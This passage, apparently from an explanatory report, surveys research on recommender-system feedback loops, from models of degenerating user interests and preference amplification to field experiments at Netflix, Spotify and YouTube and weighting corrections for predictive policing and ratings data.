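The theorem sets no time limit, so even a very stable user can count as weakly degenerate. Suppose δ is −0.01, so that each click satisfies her a little and lowers her interest, while each showing without a click raises it. Her interest now tends to move back towards zero, and it stays within 0.2 of zero about 95% of the time. The conditions of Theorem 1 still hold, because an extremely unlikely run of outcomes could take her interest to 3 or beyond, but the expected wait for this is far longer than the age of the universe.

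Theorem 2 gives strong degeneracy, and needs two more conditions. Write f̄(μ) for the average change at interest μ. There must be a limit c on the size of any single change, and some ε > 0 such that

- f̄(μ) > ε for all sufficiently high μ
- f̄(μ) < −ε for all sufficiently low μ

Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1. The limit c prevents a single large setback from wiping out a long climb. The other condition means that strong likes and dislikes keep growing stronger at a pace that does not fade. Once interest is far enough out, it has a better than even chance of never coming back. If it does come back, it will leave again by Theorem 1, and eventually one departure will be permanent.

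The click model with a positive δ meets these conditions. When interest is above about 1.1, the user clicks at least 75% of the time, and the average change is more than half of δ.

Jiang and colleagues call the conditions for degeneracy very mild. That is fair for Theorem 1, whose conclusion is weak. Theorem 2 has a strong conclusion, but it assumes that a very interested user becomes more interested, on average, every time she sees the item. Given this assumption, the theorem shows that random fluctuations in her interest will not prevent degeneracy.

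### A user who tires of an item

A version without randomness makes it easier to see how much depends on the user. Suppose each showing changes her interest by the rule

μ_(t+1) = (1 + k)μ_t + b

Unless k is zero, there is one level of interest, −b/k, that a showing leaves unchanged. Each showing multiplies her distance from that level by 1 + k, so after t showings

μ_t = (μ_0 + b/k)(1 + k)^t − b/k

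The table shows two users, one with k = 0.1 and b = −0.1, and the other with k = −0.1 and b = 0.1. The unchanging level is 1 for both, and each user starts once above that level and once below it.

| Showings | k = 0.1, from 1.5 | k = 0.1, from 0.5 | k = −0.1, from 1.5 | k = −0.1, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 59.7 | −57.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

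With k = 0.1, a small difference at the start grows into extreme liking or dislike. With k = −0.1, the user who starts at 1.5 gets a little tired of the item, and her interest settles at 1 however often the platform shows it, so it does not degenerate. Interest also settles at 1 for any other k between −2 and 0, although below −1 it overshoots 1 each time before settling. Below −2, the swings keep growing.

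Jiang and colleagues conclude that a user's psychology determines whether her interests degenerate. A recommender that keeps showing an item can only speed up or slow down the process.

### Five recommenders

To compare speeds, they simulated showing a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and averaged 30 runs. The user's starting interest in each item was a random number between −1 and 1, and each item's δ was a random number between −0.01 and 0.01. The table lists the recommenders from the fastest degeneration to the slowest.

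| Recommender | How it picks five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Takes the items with the highest δ, using the simulation's true values |
| Oracle | Takes the items with the highest current interest, again using the true values |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record so far, and takes the highest draws |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Takes items it has never shown, then those with the highest click rate plus a bonus for having appeared rarely |
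| Random | Picks by chance |

With every recommender except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

The Oracle changes the user's interests faster than Thompson sampling and UCB because it predicts them perfectly and shows her what she already likes most. She will probably click, and her interest rises. Thompson sampling and UCB have to learn from clicks, so they are less accurate and sometimes show her items she feels lukewarm about, for which the average change in interest is close to zero.

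A little inaccuracy can still speed up degeneration. The Oracle starts with the five items the user likes most, and an item with a small positive δ can keep its place indefinitely, even if interest in it grows very slowly. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the Oracle's scores, it also recommended other items, and some with a large δ rose to the top. Five items with typical positive steps move the user only about 60% as fast as the five with the largest steps, according to the paper's long-run formula, so there is room for noise to speed up degeneration. Larger amounts of noise slowed it again. Exploration, which improved predictions in Burghardt and Lerman's simulation with fixed tastes, can therefore also find the items that change a user fastest.

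Even random recommendations lead to degeneration, but slowly. Each item appears in 5% of the steps, or about 250 times in 5,000, so interest in it can move by 2.5 at most. Interest in an item with a positive δ still grows without limit over time, because only how many times the item is shown matters.

About half of the items have a negative δ, and interest in those hovers near zero, as in the example above. Jiang and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that, by Theorem 2, interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. The user as a whole still degenerates, because interest in the other half does diverge.

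A bigger difficulty is that the speed mostly measures changes in interest that produce no change in behaviour a platform could observe. A user's interest in an item shown at every step can reach about 50, but at an interest of 5 the user already clicks 99.3% of the time.

### Larger catalogues and limits on repetition

If degeneration depends on the number of showings, one remedy is to limit how often a user sees any item. A platform with a fixed catalogue cannot do this forever, because it has to recommend five items at every step and at least one item will eventually exceed any limit. With a cap of ten showings per item, the platform would need a new item every two steps. Jiang and colleagues show that, in general, the catalogue must grow at least in proportion to time.

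A large fixed catalogue delays degeneration with some recommenders. UCB tries every item once before repeating any, so with 10,000 items it shows only items the user has never seen for the first 2,000 steps. Degeneration also slows under Thompson sampling and random selection as the catalogue gets larger. It speeds up under the two oracles, because a larger catalogue contains more extreme items for them to find.

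Jiang and colleagues then let the catalogue grow from 100 items over 10,000 steps and averaged the results of ten runs. The middle column of the table gives the average number of times random selection would show a given original item.

| Growth of the catalogue | Items at the end | Showings of an original item | Recommenders that stopped degenerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 | None |
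| With the square root of time | 600 | About 128 | Random and, nearly, UCB |
| In proportion to time | 50,100 | About 6 | Random, UCB and Thompson sampling |

"Stopped" here means that the user's interests levelled off within 10,000 steps. Under random selection, the original items keep reappearing indefinitely, though less and less often, so adding new items slows degeneration, but only a cap on how often each item is shown rules it out. UCB with proportional growth in effect caps each item at one showing, because the five new items that arrive at each step take all five places. The user is protected from degeneration because she never sees any item again, even a favourite. Interests degenerated under the oracles at every rate of growth, since the oracles don't have to pick new items.

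The remedy also depends on what counts as an item. In the model, an item can be a whole category, and a video site that gains new videos every minute seldom gains a new subject. If a user is interested in woodworking generally, the platform would have to cap the whole subject, because a cap on each video achieves little when another woodworking video takes its place.

### When items resemble each other

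The model leaves this problem out because it treats items as independent, so a click on one woodworking video has no effect on interest in another. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) criticise this assumption because recommenders infer interest in one item from reactions to similar ones. Their model, developed at Harvard and Facebook, uses matrix factorization to combine the user's list of tastes, u, with an item's fixed features into a score, s. The platform predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s), and picks items at random with odds that rise steeply with the score.

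The user then differs slightly from the prediction. She likes items with positive scores a little more than predicted, and items with negative scores a little less. The gap is

γ × α × 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily she is influenced, and α is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones. With γ at 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the platform predicts a 62% chance that she will like the item, and the true chance is 79%. The platform retrains, raises the score to match, and finds her a little ahead of it again. At a score of 2 the gap has almost closed, at 88.1% predicted and 88.6% true. Kalimeris and colleagues chose this shape because someone with a firm opinion is unlikely to change it much.

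They prove that, if the items' features vary enough, the platform's estimate stops changing only at u = 0, which represents a user with no tastes at all. From anywhere else, the length of u increases at every update. If the features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero. They call this preference amplification.

The proof gives no rate, which Kalimeris and colleagues leave as an open question, but the rate matters. In the simplest case, with one item, γ at 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the score rises from 0.5 to 2 in about 50 updates, but takes about 8,000 to reach 3 and more than ten million to reach 4. The score has no upper limit, but in practice it would stop rising once a real user had a 95% chance of liking the item.

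In simulations with many items, users' tastes changed substantially in a short time. Kalimeris and colleagues ran 200 updates on 100,000 artificial items, and 750 on film and song ratings from MovieLens and Yahoo. The average chance that a user would like an item moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for the rest, and recommendations concentrated on items similar to the user's first estimated tastes. Users with a higher γ changed faster. When the updates used small random samples of items, as they do in practice, tastes still moved to extremes, but the recommendations narrowed less clearly and varied a lot between runs.

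Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week trial on Facebook's video recommender, with 37,000 users in each group. For all of these users, videos with borderline nudity had made up more than 25% of what they saw on average over a week. For one group, the platform multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. These users saw fewer of them and interacted up to 2% more with content overall. The researchers present this as evidence that echo chambers can make a user's experience worse. But the trial did not measure anyone's tastes, and if the loop had amplified a liking for these videos, showing fewer of them should have reduced engagement. The result fits at least as well with the explanation that users had never wanted so many of these videos or had tired of them.

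### Tastes that stay within bounds

Other plausible rules never lead to unlimited interest. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, start from mere exposure, the finding in psychology that people come to like what they see often. If π is the user's taste and v the item she sees, both written as lists of features, her taste moves a fixed fraction γ of the way towards the item:

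π_(t+1) = π_t + γ(v_t − π_t)

Her new taste is an average of her old taste and the item, so it can never go beyond the range of what the platform offers. In one dimension, this is the linear rule above with k = −γ and b = γv. The user in the table with k = −0.1 is an example, with γ = 0.1 and v = 1. Her interest in the item rises if it starts below 1 and falls if it starts above 1.

Tastes can narrow even when they are bounded. In Curmei and colleagues' simulations, a recommender that always picked the highest predicted rating drew the user's taste to a single item. Dean and Morgenstern (2022) get the same outcome in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, where tastes have a fixed length and only their direction can change. Each time the user is shown an item, her taste turns towards it if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it. If her affinity for an item is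 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the step size is 0.1, ten showings raise it to 0.83 and twenty to 0.97. A platform that wants high ratings therefore hardly needs to know what she likes, because it can repeat any item she feels slightly positive about until she likes it strongly.

Dean and Morgenstern also describe a way to avoid this. If the catalogue is varied enough, the platform can keep her preferences roughly the same by recommending items whose effects on them cancel out, such as equal numbers on either side of her current taste.

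Forgetting can also limit the loop. In *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) took Jiang and colleagues' click model, with δ between 0 and 0.01, and gave the user a small chance of losing interest at each step. They prove that this keeps her average interest bounded. Adding unbiased random noise to her interest does not stop the loop. The bound is lower when she forgets more often. If her interest resets completely once in 100 steps, the bound on its average is about 0.5, close to neutral. If it resets once in 1,000 steps, the bound is about 5, which allows her to click almost every time.

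Boredom can lead a recommender that maximizes clicks to offer variety. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model in which a user's enjoyment of an item falls each time it is shown in a row and recovers while it isn't shown. If all items follow the same predictable pattern, the best long-run strategy is to always show the item the user would enjoy most at that moment, which means switching items as the user tires of each one.

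These models also differ on whether varied recommendations help. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a cookery video affects a user's interest in woodworking only by taking up a place on the list, so variety only delays degeneration. Political opinion may work differently, because an article from the other side can make a reader's views less extreme. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which users drift to extreme opinions under ordinary recommendations but stay away from the extremes if the platform occasionally shows them differing content. Showing that content reduces engagement somewhat.

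### How much depends on the assumed user

Curmei and colleagues object to both models of runaway taste. They argue that unlimited interest in one kind of content is implausible, so the rule that predicts it must be wrong. Jiang and colleagues' results partly answer this objection because they also apply to interest measured on a bounded scale, where degeneration means getting arbitrarily close to one end. For example, the chance of a click might approach 100%. But Curmei and colleagues also think real people are unlikely to end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time, and changing the scale doesn't address that objection.

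They criticize how Kalimeris and colleagues model cause and effect. In the model, a user's true liking for an item is the platform's prediction plus a small gap, so the platform's estimate directly shapes her taste. If an engineer erased her profile and set every score to zero, the model would give her a 50% chance of liking any item, whereas a real user would keep her tastes and get worse recommendations.

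In laboratory experiments, exposure has both increased and reduced people's interest. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra exposure to pictures of invented products raised people's ratings of the products' proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute. Exposures this short are weak evidence about the effects of using a platform for years, and Curmei and colleagues did not test their models on platform data. Their formula for how people respond to pleasant and unpleasant surprises predicts large swings in taste that, as far as they know, psychologists have not observed.

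Jiang and colleagues concede much of this. They write that designers typically do not know how a real user's interests change, and they study the degenerate case because it is the one that would need a remedy. They also list the independence of items and users as a limitation. Interest cannot be observed directly, so testing the model requires an observable proxy, such as ratings. In the conference version of the paper, they report trying this on MovieLens, where an earlier study had found that the films users were offered and watched became less varied over time. The results were inconclusive because they changed with the choice of proxy.

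## What has been measured on real platforms

On a real platform, nobody can set users' tastes or rerun the past without the recommender. Researchers outside the companies rarely get the data, and most studies last only a few weeks. Barlacchi and colleagues give these as reasons why so much work on feedback loops relies on simulation. Field studies measure parts of the loop, and their findings about its effects conflict.

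### What would show a loop

To detect a feedback loop, a study has to cover several rounds of retraining, because a fixed recommender can change what people watch but cannot learn from the change. It also needs a comparison group that the recommender has not influenced, since tastes and catalogues change for other reasons. Finally, it has to track the outcome over time. A self-reinforcing loop should widen the gap between the groups as the platform retrains, at least at first, while a one-off effect of different recommendations would appear at once and then stay about the same size.

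Platforms usually test changes by assigning users at random to a treatment group, which gets the change, or a control group, which doesn't. These tests can miss a feedback loop, because data from both groups train the same model.

Suppose a platform has a million users, and 1% of them click on a certain video each day, for a total of 10,000 clicks. The platform redesigns the page for a random 10% of users, and their daily clicks on the video double from 1,000 to 2,000. Total clicks rise to 11,000, whereas a full launch would have raised them to 20,000, so the next model is trained on data showing a 10% rise instead of a 100% rise. If that model then ranks the video higher, it does so for both groups. Comparing the groups cancels out that effect, so the experiment measures the direct effect of the redesign but misses most of the feedback loop.

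Statisticians call this problem interference, meaning that one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. The Los Angeles patrol trial had a similar flaw, because it used the same crime file on treatment and control days.

The subtraction doesn't remove all of a loop's effect, because a recommender also keeps a profile of each user, based mostly on her own history, and the profiles of treated and control users can diverge. A user-level experiment can therefore detect a loop that runs through one person's profile, like the woodworking fan's, but largely misses one that runs through an item's overall popularity, like the one that kept video X ahead of video Y. To measure a loop through popularity, a platform could train a separate model on each group's data, but each model would then have less data, which might itself change the recommendations.

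### A reminder to go to sleep

The most direct field evidence that a brief change in exposure can alter later recommendations comes from an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). Twenty-eight celebrities had recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped once one of the videos had appeared in a user's feed, so each treated user got at most one boosted video, in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

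Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 control users during the campaign and for eight weeks afterwards. About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control users. Late-night use of the app went up by 14.75% in the treatment group, and total use by 2.18%. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, then the difference was no longer detectable.

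The researchers' explanation resembles the woodworking example. They think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and related content, and that the boosted video supplied the missing data. The retrained system then changed its recommendations. Their main evidence is that the treated users' feeds still differed from the control group's after the boost ended. The table shows the changes in some categories, relative to the control group's share.

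| Category | Share of control users' recommendations | Change in campaign week | Change in the next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.26% | −1.00% |
| Automobiles | 2.33% | −1.47% | −1.79% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. Users also became more likely to play whatever the platform recommended, but this increase did not follow the same pattern. Luo and colleagues argue that if the reminders had worked only as advertising for celebrities, users would have become more interested mainly in celebrity-related categories. They say their results are consistent with relearning, but that they cannot fully rule out a general increase in users' attachment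 to the platform.

A lasting change in bedtime might explain some of the same results. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so users who now stayed up later would see more of whatever it tends to recommend at night, even if their profiles had not changed. That might explain why games gained so much more than celebrity entertainment. But live-stream viewing did not rise, which is a little surprising if users were simply spending more of the night on the app. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help to separate these explanations.

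Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. Luo and colleagues expected the share of celebrity content to change most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups of users are not statistically significant. The tests on categories also treat each user's many days as independent observations, which overstates the certainty of the changes.

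Interference probably made the estimates too small, because some of what the model learned from treated users would have reached the control users. Luo and colleagues expect this effect to be limited, since only a tenth of users were treated and a user's profile depends mostly on their own behaviour.

The experiment is therefore good, though not conclusive, evidence of a loop through individual profiles. The gap between the groups shrank over time, so the loop was not a runaway one. The study does not show that users' choices narrowed or that viewing became concentrated on fewer videos, and its results could reflect either a change in users' tastes or the recommender's discovery of tastes they already had.

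### Hits and the middle of the catalogue

In a large recent experiment at Netflix, updates to the recommender made viewing less concentrated on hits, the opposite of the effect expected from popularity bias. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the pre-experiment recommender, while the other got each improvement as Netflix released it. All the researchers worked for Netflix.

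The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures concentration as the sum of the squares of every title's share. If viewing is spread evenly over 1,000 titles, the index is 1,000 × 0.001², or 0.001, and it rises as a few titles take more of the total. With the updated recommender, the index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. For plays, that is equivalent to going from 1,000 equally popular titles to about 1,012. The effect on plays was probably smaller because people can also search for a hit or continue a series they have already started.

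The shift was mostly from the top 5% of titles to those between the 50th and 95th percentiles of popularity. The bottom half of the catalogue hardly gained. Aridor and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data each title generates. When a recommender has little data on who would like a title, it recommends a hit instead. Better algorithms can find the audience for a moderately popular title from the same number of plays, but the least popular titles still get too few. A feedback loop that keeps obscure titles obscure could produce this result, but so could a bottom half made up of titles that few people would enjoy.

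Subscribers with the updated recommender also watched for 0.37% more hours, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%, so there is no sign that individual viewing became narrower.

The experiment compares two versions of a recommender, so it cannot show what people would watch without one. If both versions learned from data pooled across subscribers, a loop that favoured hits would have affected both groups, and its effect would have largely cancelled out in the comparison. Aridor and colleagues therefore show that improving an algorithm can reduce concentration across users, but not whether repeated retraining increases it. They did not measure changes in taste.

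*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) used a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate how viewing would change under other recommenders. Matrix factorization or a list of the most popular titles would make viewing less diverse, while random recommendations would make it barely more diverse than it is now. The researchers inferred the effect of recommending a title mainly from ordinary viewing records, assuming that differences in exposure are effectively random once the model accounts for what is known about the user and the title. They checked part of this analysis against a randomized experiment. The results suggest that Netflix's current recommender concentrates viewing less than older methods would, but comparing algorithms does not measure the effect of a feedback loop over time.

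In a randomized field experiment at a retailer, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that a recommender made sales more concentrated. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports that the recommender had a neutral or positive effect on the variety of what each customer bought, but reduced the variety of sales overall. This matches the example of the three customers who all switch to the same best-sellers. The experiment does not establish a feedback loop, because a recommender that suggests a narrow range of products could have this effect without any retraining.

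The retailer's result differs from Netflix's partly because the two experiments made different comparisons. The retailer's experiment compared having no recommender with having one, while Netflix's compared a good recommender with a slightly better one. A recommender could concentrate sales when a company introduces it and then concentrate them less as it improves.

### The range of one person's choices

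In an experiment on Spotify, Holtz and colleagues found that personalized recommendations reduced variety for each person and increased it across people, the reverse of the retail result. The experiment included 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. From 18 April to 2 May 2019, all of them had a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For the treatment group, a neural network filled the shelf with ten podcasts based on each person's music listening. The control group got the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same sex, age group and country.

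Personalization raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%. It also narrowed the range of each person's listening, as measured by Shannon entropy, which is zero if all of a person's streams are in one category and rises as they spread evenly over more categories. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the group that received personalization.

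That comparison could mislead, because personalization also led more people to try podcasts, and these newcomers may have listened differently. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast whichever shelf they saw. The reduction for this group was 11.3%, so newcomers do not explain the result. A measure of how much listeners differed from one another was about 6% higher in the treatment group.

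The treatment group's listening also narrowed slightly outside the shelf. Entropy was 3.3% lower for podcasts that people found elsewhere in the app, but this figure is less reliable because the people who went looking may have differed between the two groups. A field experiment by Claussen and colleagues (2019), cited by Holtz and colleagues, also found that personalization reduced the variety of what each person chose, including on parts of a website that were not personalized.

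Retraining cannot explain the narrowing at Spotify, because the company chose the ten podcasts before the experiment and never updated them. The shelf also disappeared once a user had streamed or followed any podcast. After the experiment, the differences between the groups quickly shrank, and some vanished. If two weeks of recommendations had changed people's tastes much, or changed what the rest of the app recommended, some of the effect should have lasted. The experiment shows that individual users' listening narrowed while the recommendations were displayed, but it shows no concentration across users and no lasting change in taste.

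*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) covers the same service over a longer period and on a much larger scale, with about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million paying users during four weeks of July 2019. Its measure of diversity accounts for how similar the songs are, whereas a Gini coefficient gives the same score to someone who alternates between two Beatles songs and someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Anderson and colleagues represented each song by a list of 40 numbers, so that songs that often share a playlist have similar lists. A user's score is the average similarity between the songs she played and the midpoint of all her songs, so a high score means narrow listening.

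For most users, the songs Spotify chose were more alike than the songs they chose themselves. Between July 2018 and July 2019, users whose listening became more varied shifted away from Spotify's selections and towards their own.

People may turn to Spotify's selections when they want more of the same and choose for themselves when they want to explore. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as associations. Their category of algorithm-driven listening also includes charts and editors' playlists, so not all of the difference has to do with recommendation algorithms.

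The year-on-year comparison also cannot detect a loop that narrowed everyone's listening by a similar amount, because it ranks each user against others who were about equally active in the same month, and those ranks would stay the same. The study therefore shows that listening through the service's selections is narrower, but not that the selections narrowed users' listening over time. It did not test for concentration across users or for changed tastes.

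*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020), another study, examined how people's listening changed after they started using Spotify. New users listened to a larger number of different things, which by itself makes any two people more likely to overlap. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that listeners became less similar to one another, and the effect grew over time. This is evidence against growing concentration, but new subscribers get a huge catalogue as well as a recommender, and either could be responsible.

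The importance of a comparison group is clearest on MovieLens, a film site whose data many simulations use. In *Exploring the filter bubble*, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) used the site's long rating histories. They discarded each user's first 15 ratings because the site had picked those films to learn about the user. They also discarded the next three months of ratings, when users might still have been rating films they had seen before joining. They then divided the rest of each user's history into blocks of ten ratings and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were.

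The films that MovieLens recommended became more alike over time, and so did the films that users rated. Nguyen and colleagues compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any, and found that the range of films narrowed less for those who took recommendations. The overall trend therefore does not by itself show that the recommender narrowed users' tastes.

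The researchers suggest that narrowing is a natural part of developing preferences, and that a recommender can slow it. In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, individual diversity also fell without recommendations. But the MovieLens users chose whether to follow the recommendations, and those who did may already have been more curious about unfamiliar films. Ratings are also an imperfect record of viewing, since users can watch a film without rating it. The study does not establish that the recommender caused the narrowing it found in individual users, and it does not address concentration across users.

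### Political videos and political views

Research on YouTube has focused on whether recommendations lead people to extreme political content. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020, cited in Barlacchi and colleagues' review) documented increased exposure to extreme content through chains of recommendations. Such chains show where a user could end up, but not whether she would have watched similar videos anyway.

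*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) used automated accounts to compare YouTube's recommendations with users' own choices. Each bot first watched the videos in a real person's history to give it a similar profile. Some bots then continued with that person's actual choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content. The difference was greatest for bots that copied people who watched a lot of partisan content. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan lean after about 30 videos, while those on the home page changed more slowly.

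This is evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender pushes people towards partisan content faster than they would go themselves. However, earlier recommendations may have shaped the real people's choices, so those choices are not a reliable guide to what they would watch without the recommender. The study found no narrowing towards partisan content, but its runs were short and the bots had no tastes that could change, so it cannot exclude a slow change in users. It also cannot exclude a loop that affects everyone at once, because all the bots used a recommender that YouTube had already trained on other people's viewing.

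Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants to test whether recommendations change people's views (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). They built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and varied whether the recommendations were politically balanced or slanted. Even strongly slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' opinions about policy.

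These experiments found little change in political attitudes, the closest thing to taste that they measured. They did not test for concentration across users, and they were too short to show the effects of months or years of exposure. In the click model of Jiang and colleagues, a mild interest can take hundreds of showings to become extreme, so an experiment of this length would miss even a loop that is certain in the model.

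## How the loops can be broken, and what each remedy costs

A police department or a platform can guard against a feedback loop without first proving that it has one. The easiest first step is to correct the existing data. If the operator knows how likely the system was to observe each place or item, it can undo much of the effect of uneven observation.

### Taking the patrols out of the record

In the urn model, where x is A's share of the record, the officer discovers a crime in A with probability xλ_A and one in B with probability (1 − x)λ_B. The new records therefore depend partly on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues fix this with a second draw. When the officer discovers a crime, the department draws another ball from the urn and records the crime only if that ball carries the other area's mark. A crime discovered in A therefore enters the record with probability 1 − x, and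 one discovered in B with probability x. The chance of a new record on any day becomes

- x(1 − x)λ_A for area A
- x(1 − x)λ_B for area B

Since x(1 − x) appears in both, new records arrive in the ratio of λ_A to λ_B, however the department currently splits its patrols. The average daily movement of A's share is now

x(1 − x)(λ_A − (λ_A + λ_B)x) / N

This is positive when x is below λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B) and negative when x is above it, so A's share moves towards the proportional value from either side.

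Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, each patrol has a 50% chance of discovering a crime, and 90 of 100 patrols go to A. Officers discover about 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. If the department keeps 10% of the discoveries from A and 90% of those from B, 4.5 remain from each. The two areas then look equal, as they should, but the department has discarded 41 of the 50 discoveries. With a split of 99 to 1, it would discard 98% of them.

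Dividing each area's count by its selection probability, as in the invented city, gives the same answer without discarding anything, since 45/0.9 and 5/0.1 are both 50. Horvitz and Thompson proposed this weighting in 1952 for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Ensign and colleagues describe their fix as a variant of this method. With two areas the match is exact, because the chance of keeping a record from A, 1 − x, equals x(1 − x) divided by A's selection probability, x.

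With more than two areas, the two methods give different results. Ensign and colleagues expect their solution to generalise, though they foresee technical difficulties with small probabilities. But if a hundred areas each get about 1% of the patrols, the second ball nearly always carries a different mark from the first, so the department keeps 99% of its discoveries and hardly corrects anything. It would have to keep each discovery with a probability inversely proportional to the area's chance of being selected. If three areas get 60%, 30% and 10% of the patrols, for example, it could keep a sixth of the discoveries from the first, a third from the second and all of them from the third.

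Ensign and colleagues filter only the discovered incidents, not the reported ones, though they also adjust the weight of reports.

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on the Oakland data. In one pair of areas, the starting record held 609 incidents for one area and 7 for the other, although the estimated crime rates would give the first area only 61% of the patrols. The filtered urn still appeared to converge to the right share. They then applied the filter to the data going into PredPol, without changing the program's formula. Each day in the simulation, the program trained on the previous 180 days of incidents, and the department chose between two areas at random in proportion to their forecasts. They ran this one-year simulation 300 times. With the filter, patrol shares fluctuated around the correct value, whereas without it they varied wildly between runs and did not settle at that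 value.

The filtered results were still quite noisy, which Ensign and colleagues take as a further sign that PredPol's forecasts are somewhat unreliable. The filter probably added some of the noise, because it discards about half of the discoveries at the correct split for the two busiest areas.

### Where the correction breaks down

Dropping and weighting both work only if every area has some chance of being patrolled. The PredPol test met this condition because the simulated department chose areas at random. A department that sends officers only to the top boxes on a ranked list would also have to change how it assigns patrols.

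Weighted counts become unreliable when the probability of a visit is small, even if it is well above zero. Suppose both areas have a discovery rate of 10% per visit, and the officer goes to B on 1% of days. Over 100 days, the weighted count for B averages 10, which is correct, but about nine times in ten it is zero, and a single discovery makes it 100. Its standard deviation is about 32, compared with 3 for A. A common response is to cap the weights, as *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) does to reduce variability when training data are limited. If the department treats every probability below 5% as 5%, the standard deviation for B falls to about 6, but the average falls from 10 to 2, which brings back much of the error the weights were meant to correct.

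The department also needs to know where its officers went. Suppose the software assigns 90% of patrols to A, but officers ignore it often enough that the actual split is 70 to 30. With equal crime and a 50% discovery rate, 100 patrols find 35 crimes in A and 15 in B. Dividing by the planned shares gives 39 for A and 150 for B, so the correction gives B 79% of the crime. An uncorrected count would give B 30%, which is closer to the true 50%. Location records from patrol cars would solve this, but as The Markup found, departments seldom have good data on how officers responded to predictions.

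The correction also doesn't remove the bias caused by unequal discovery rates. If areas A and B have equal crime but officers discover it at twice the rate in A, A's corrected share settles at two-thirds instead of half. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work if discoveries and reports don't track the true crime rates.

### Weighting clicks and ratings

A platform is often better placed than a police department to use weighting, because its own software decides what to show. Weighting immediately restores the tie between the two equally good videos. Everyone saw X, so its 200 clicks a day remain 200, while only 40% of visitors saw Y, so its 80 clicks become 80/0.4 = 200.

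In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues apply the same idea to ratings. They treat recommending a film like giving a patient a drug, where the analyst wants to know how people who did not get it would have responded to it. To test a model, they take its error on each rating they have, divide it by the probability of observing that rating, add up the results, and divide the total by the number of possible user-film pairs.

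They checked this on a complete table of ratings built from MovieLens data, revealing about 5% of it. A five-star rating was 64 times as likely to be revealed as a one-star rating. One model predicted five stars for many films that users had given one star, and another did the same for many films given four stars. The first model's true average error was 0.102 stars and the second's was 0.026, but an ordinary average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173. The worse model looked much better because the revealed ratings included hardly any of the one-star ratings it got wrong. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

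Schnabel and colleagues also trained models with these weights and tested them on ratings of randomly chosen items. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99 on song ratings from Yahoo, and from 1.20 to 1.09 on ratings of coats from a simulated online shop. In both datasets, users had chosen most of the items they rated, so the researchers had to estimate the selection probabilities. For Yahoo they used about 2,700 ratings of random songs, compared with 300,000 ratings in the training data. For the coats they used only information about the shoppers and the products, with no random ratings.

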